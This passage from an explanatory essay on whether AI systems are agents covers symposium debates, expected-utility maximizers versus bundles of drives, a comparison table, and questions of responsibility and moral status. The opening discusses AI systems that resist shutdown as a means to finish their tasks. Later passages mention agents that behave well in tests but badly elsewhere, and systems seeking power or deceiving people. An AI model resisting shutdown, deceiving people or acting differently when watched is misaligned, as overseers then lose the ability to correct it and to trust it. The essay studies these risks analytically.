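Much of this disagreement is about what behaviour can prove. When audience members brought up AI systems that seem to resist shutdown, some participants saw possible signs of emerging agency, and others replied that behaviour alone doesn't justify attributing real desires. Both could be right, because a system can resist shutdown as a means to finishing its task. Hattiangadi's description of language models also leaves out training by reward. Because of that training, copying patterns can't fully explain what they do, though it doesn't show that they have beliefs.

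The split didn't follow academic disciplines. Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning, applied a version of the three biological conditions to learning programs and found rudimentary forms of all three, though designers had fixed the programs' goals and boundaries. Xabier Barandiaran, who co-wrote *Defining Agency*, used the same conditions and concluded that current AI is better understood as intelligence without agency. *Transforming Agency* (2024) also denies that language models are autonomous agents, and describes them as language automata that change how people exercise their own agency. Bergerot and Barandiaran differ mainly over whether rudimentary forms of the conditions are enough for agency, which no experiment on the programs would settle.

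The philosopher Jeff Sebo suggested dropping the question of whether a system is "really" an agent. He distinguished minimal agency, which requires only pursuing goals adaptively, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs and desires, and from rational agency, which adds the ability to revise them for reasons. He also warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, whose own goals depend heavily on biology and upbringing. Another participant, the ethicist Dominic Martin, advised starting with the practical question, such as who is responsible.

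### Ideal maximizers and bundles of drives

AI safety researchers have their own dispute about which kind of agent to take as a model. Many classic arguments about dangerous AI assume an agent that ranks all outcomes on one scale and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and u(o) is how much the agent values it. People usually expect advanced AI to behave like this because agents that don't can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. In what economists call a money pump, a trader can charge the agent three cents for three swaps that leave it with the fruit it started with, then repeat the cycle.

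Critics reply that avoiding money pumps doesn't require a complete ranking. Suppose the software agent has written a fast repair and a readable one and can't rank them. It also has a slightly slower version of the fast repair, which it can't rank against the readable one either. If it swaps freely between repairs it can't rank, it may go from the fast one to the readable one and then to the slower one, and end up worse off. But it can avoid this by switching only to a repair it prefers. Defenders may say that an agent with this rule is still maximizing something. In that loose sense almost any behaviour maximizes something, so the description no longer supports predictions about dangerous conduct.

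The alternative is to model agency on living things. Animals and people seem to act on a loose collection of drives and habits that worked well enough for their ancestors or in their own past. Language models may be similar, because they learned from human writing and then received rewards for many different tasks. The model that kept fetching a useless key in a maze behaved more like an animal following a habit than a perfect maximizer.

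But evidence about today's models doesn't show what companies will build. Customers will pay for an agent that can run a business for months without losing track of its aims, so developers have a reason to train the inconsistencies out. Shea expects that developers will need special design or training to give AI agents unity of purpose. Commercial pressure might not produce a pure maximizer, though. Firms are made up of people with mixed motives, and many manage with vague missions and internal checks. Writing about AI as a ruthless maximizer may also enter the training data and encourage the behaviour it describes.

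*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) treats features such as memory as parts of a modelling strategy that researchers choose because it predicts well in a particular context. This makes the dispute easier to test. An engineer could give an agent many conflicting tasks and see whether one stable set of values predicts its choices better than a collection of habits triggered by circumstances. The answer might differ between models. It would also matter for safety, since a maximizer should pursue the same aim everywhere, while an agent driven by such habits could behave well in every test and badly in an unfamiliar setting.

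### The three cases under each standard

The table applies these standards to the bacterium, the thermostat and the software agent. Some entries extend the theories to cases their authors don't discuss.

| Standard | *E. coli* | Thermostat | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three biological conditions | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| A goal explains the behaviour better than a mechanism | Borderline | Borderline | Agent |
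| Human-like cognition | No | No | Disputed |
| Dung's five dimensions | Low on the first three, nothing on planning or intentionality | Much the same as the bacterium | Plans well, but usually waits for a request |
| Models the results of possible actions | Doubtful | No | Probably |
| Chai and Railton's seven capacities | Low profile | Close to the bottom | High profile, with a final goal set by the user |
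| People hold it answerable | No | No | Rarely; they blame the user or the company |

Only the biological conditions clearly separate the bacterium from the thermostat. Dung's dimensions hardly distinguish them, because both keep returning to a preferred state, act without a prompt and affect their surroundings directly. Most of the other standards separate the software agent from both. A biologist and an engineer can therefore each object that the other's definition misses the most important difference.

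### Prediction, responsibility and moral status

Someone who wants to predict what a machine will do should use the engineers' measures, along with a profile like Dung's. He thinks that a system must have goals before it can seek power systematically, and that long-term planning makes it more dangerous. Autonomy and efficacy matter because people can stop helping a system that depends on them. He adds that a system with neither could still do great harm by deceiving people or being used as a weapon. The ability to reflect on its goals is less clearly relevant, since it might make a system harder to control or less inclined to seek power. None of these judgments depends on whether the system maintains its own body.

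Responsibility needs a different standard. If the software agent overcharges a thousand customers, they need someone who can explain the mistake, pay them back and change how the shop works. The agent may be able to find the error, but it has no money of its own and no legal standing. Timaite and Castelle's account is the most useful here because it focuses on who has agreed, or is obliged, to answer for the result. Naming a human supervisor isn't enough because, as participants at the IVADO symposium pointed out, people gradually defer to a system that is nearly always right. The shop and the developer may therefore have to share responsibility with the employee who clicked "approve".

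Mistakes about agency can hurt people as well as cost customers money. The philosopher Alexis Morin-Martel told the symposium that as machines become harder to distinguish from people, we may start to suspect that the person we are talking to isn't a real agent. Customers who mistake a support worker for a chatbot may then be impatient with the worker and not apologize.

The biological standard seems a poor guide to moral status, which is whether something matters for its own sake. Although it picks out things for which events can go well or badly, these include bacteria, and hardly anyone thinks you wrong the bacteria you kill by washing your hands. According to Dung, the dominant view is that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Some philosophers think that certain kinds of agency would be enough without sentience. A being with long-term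 plans might have an interest in not dying, and one that reflects on its desires and endorses them might care about them in a way that matters morally. A software agent with either kind of agency would have a claim to moral status under these views, even if it never repaired any part of itself, and a sentient machine would have one under the dominant view.
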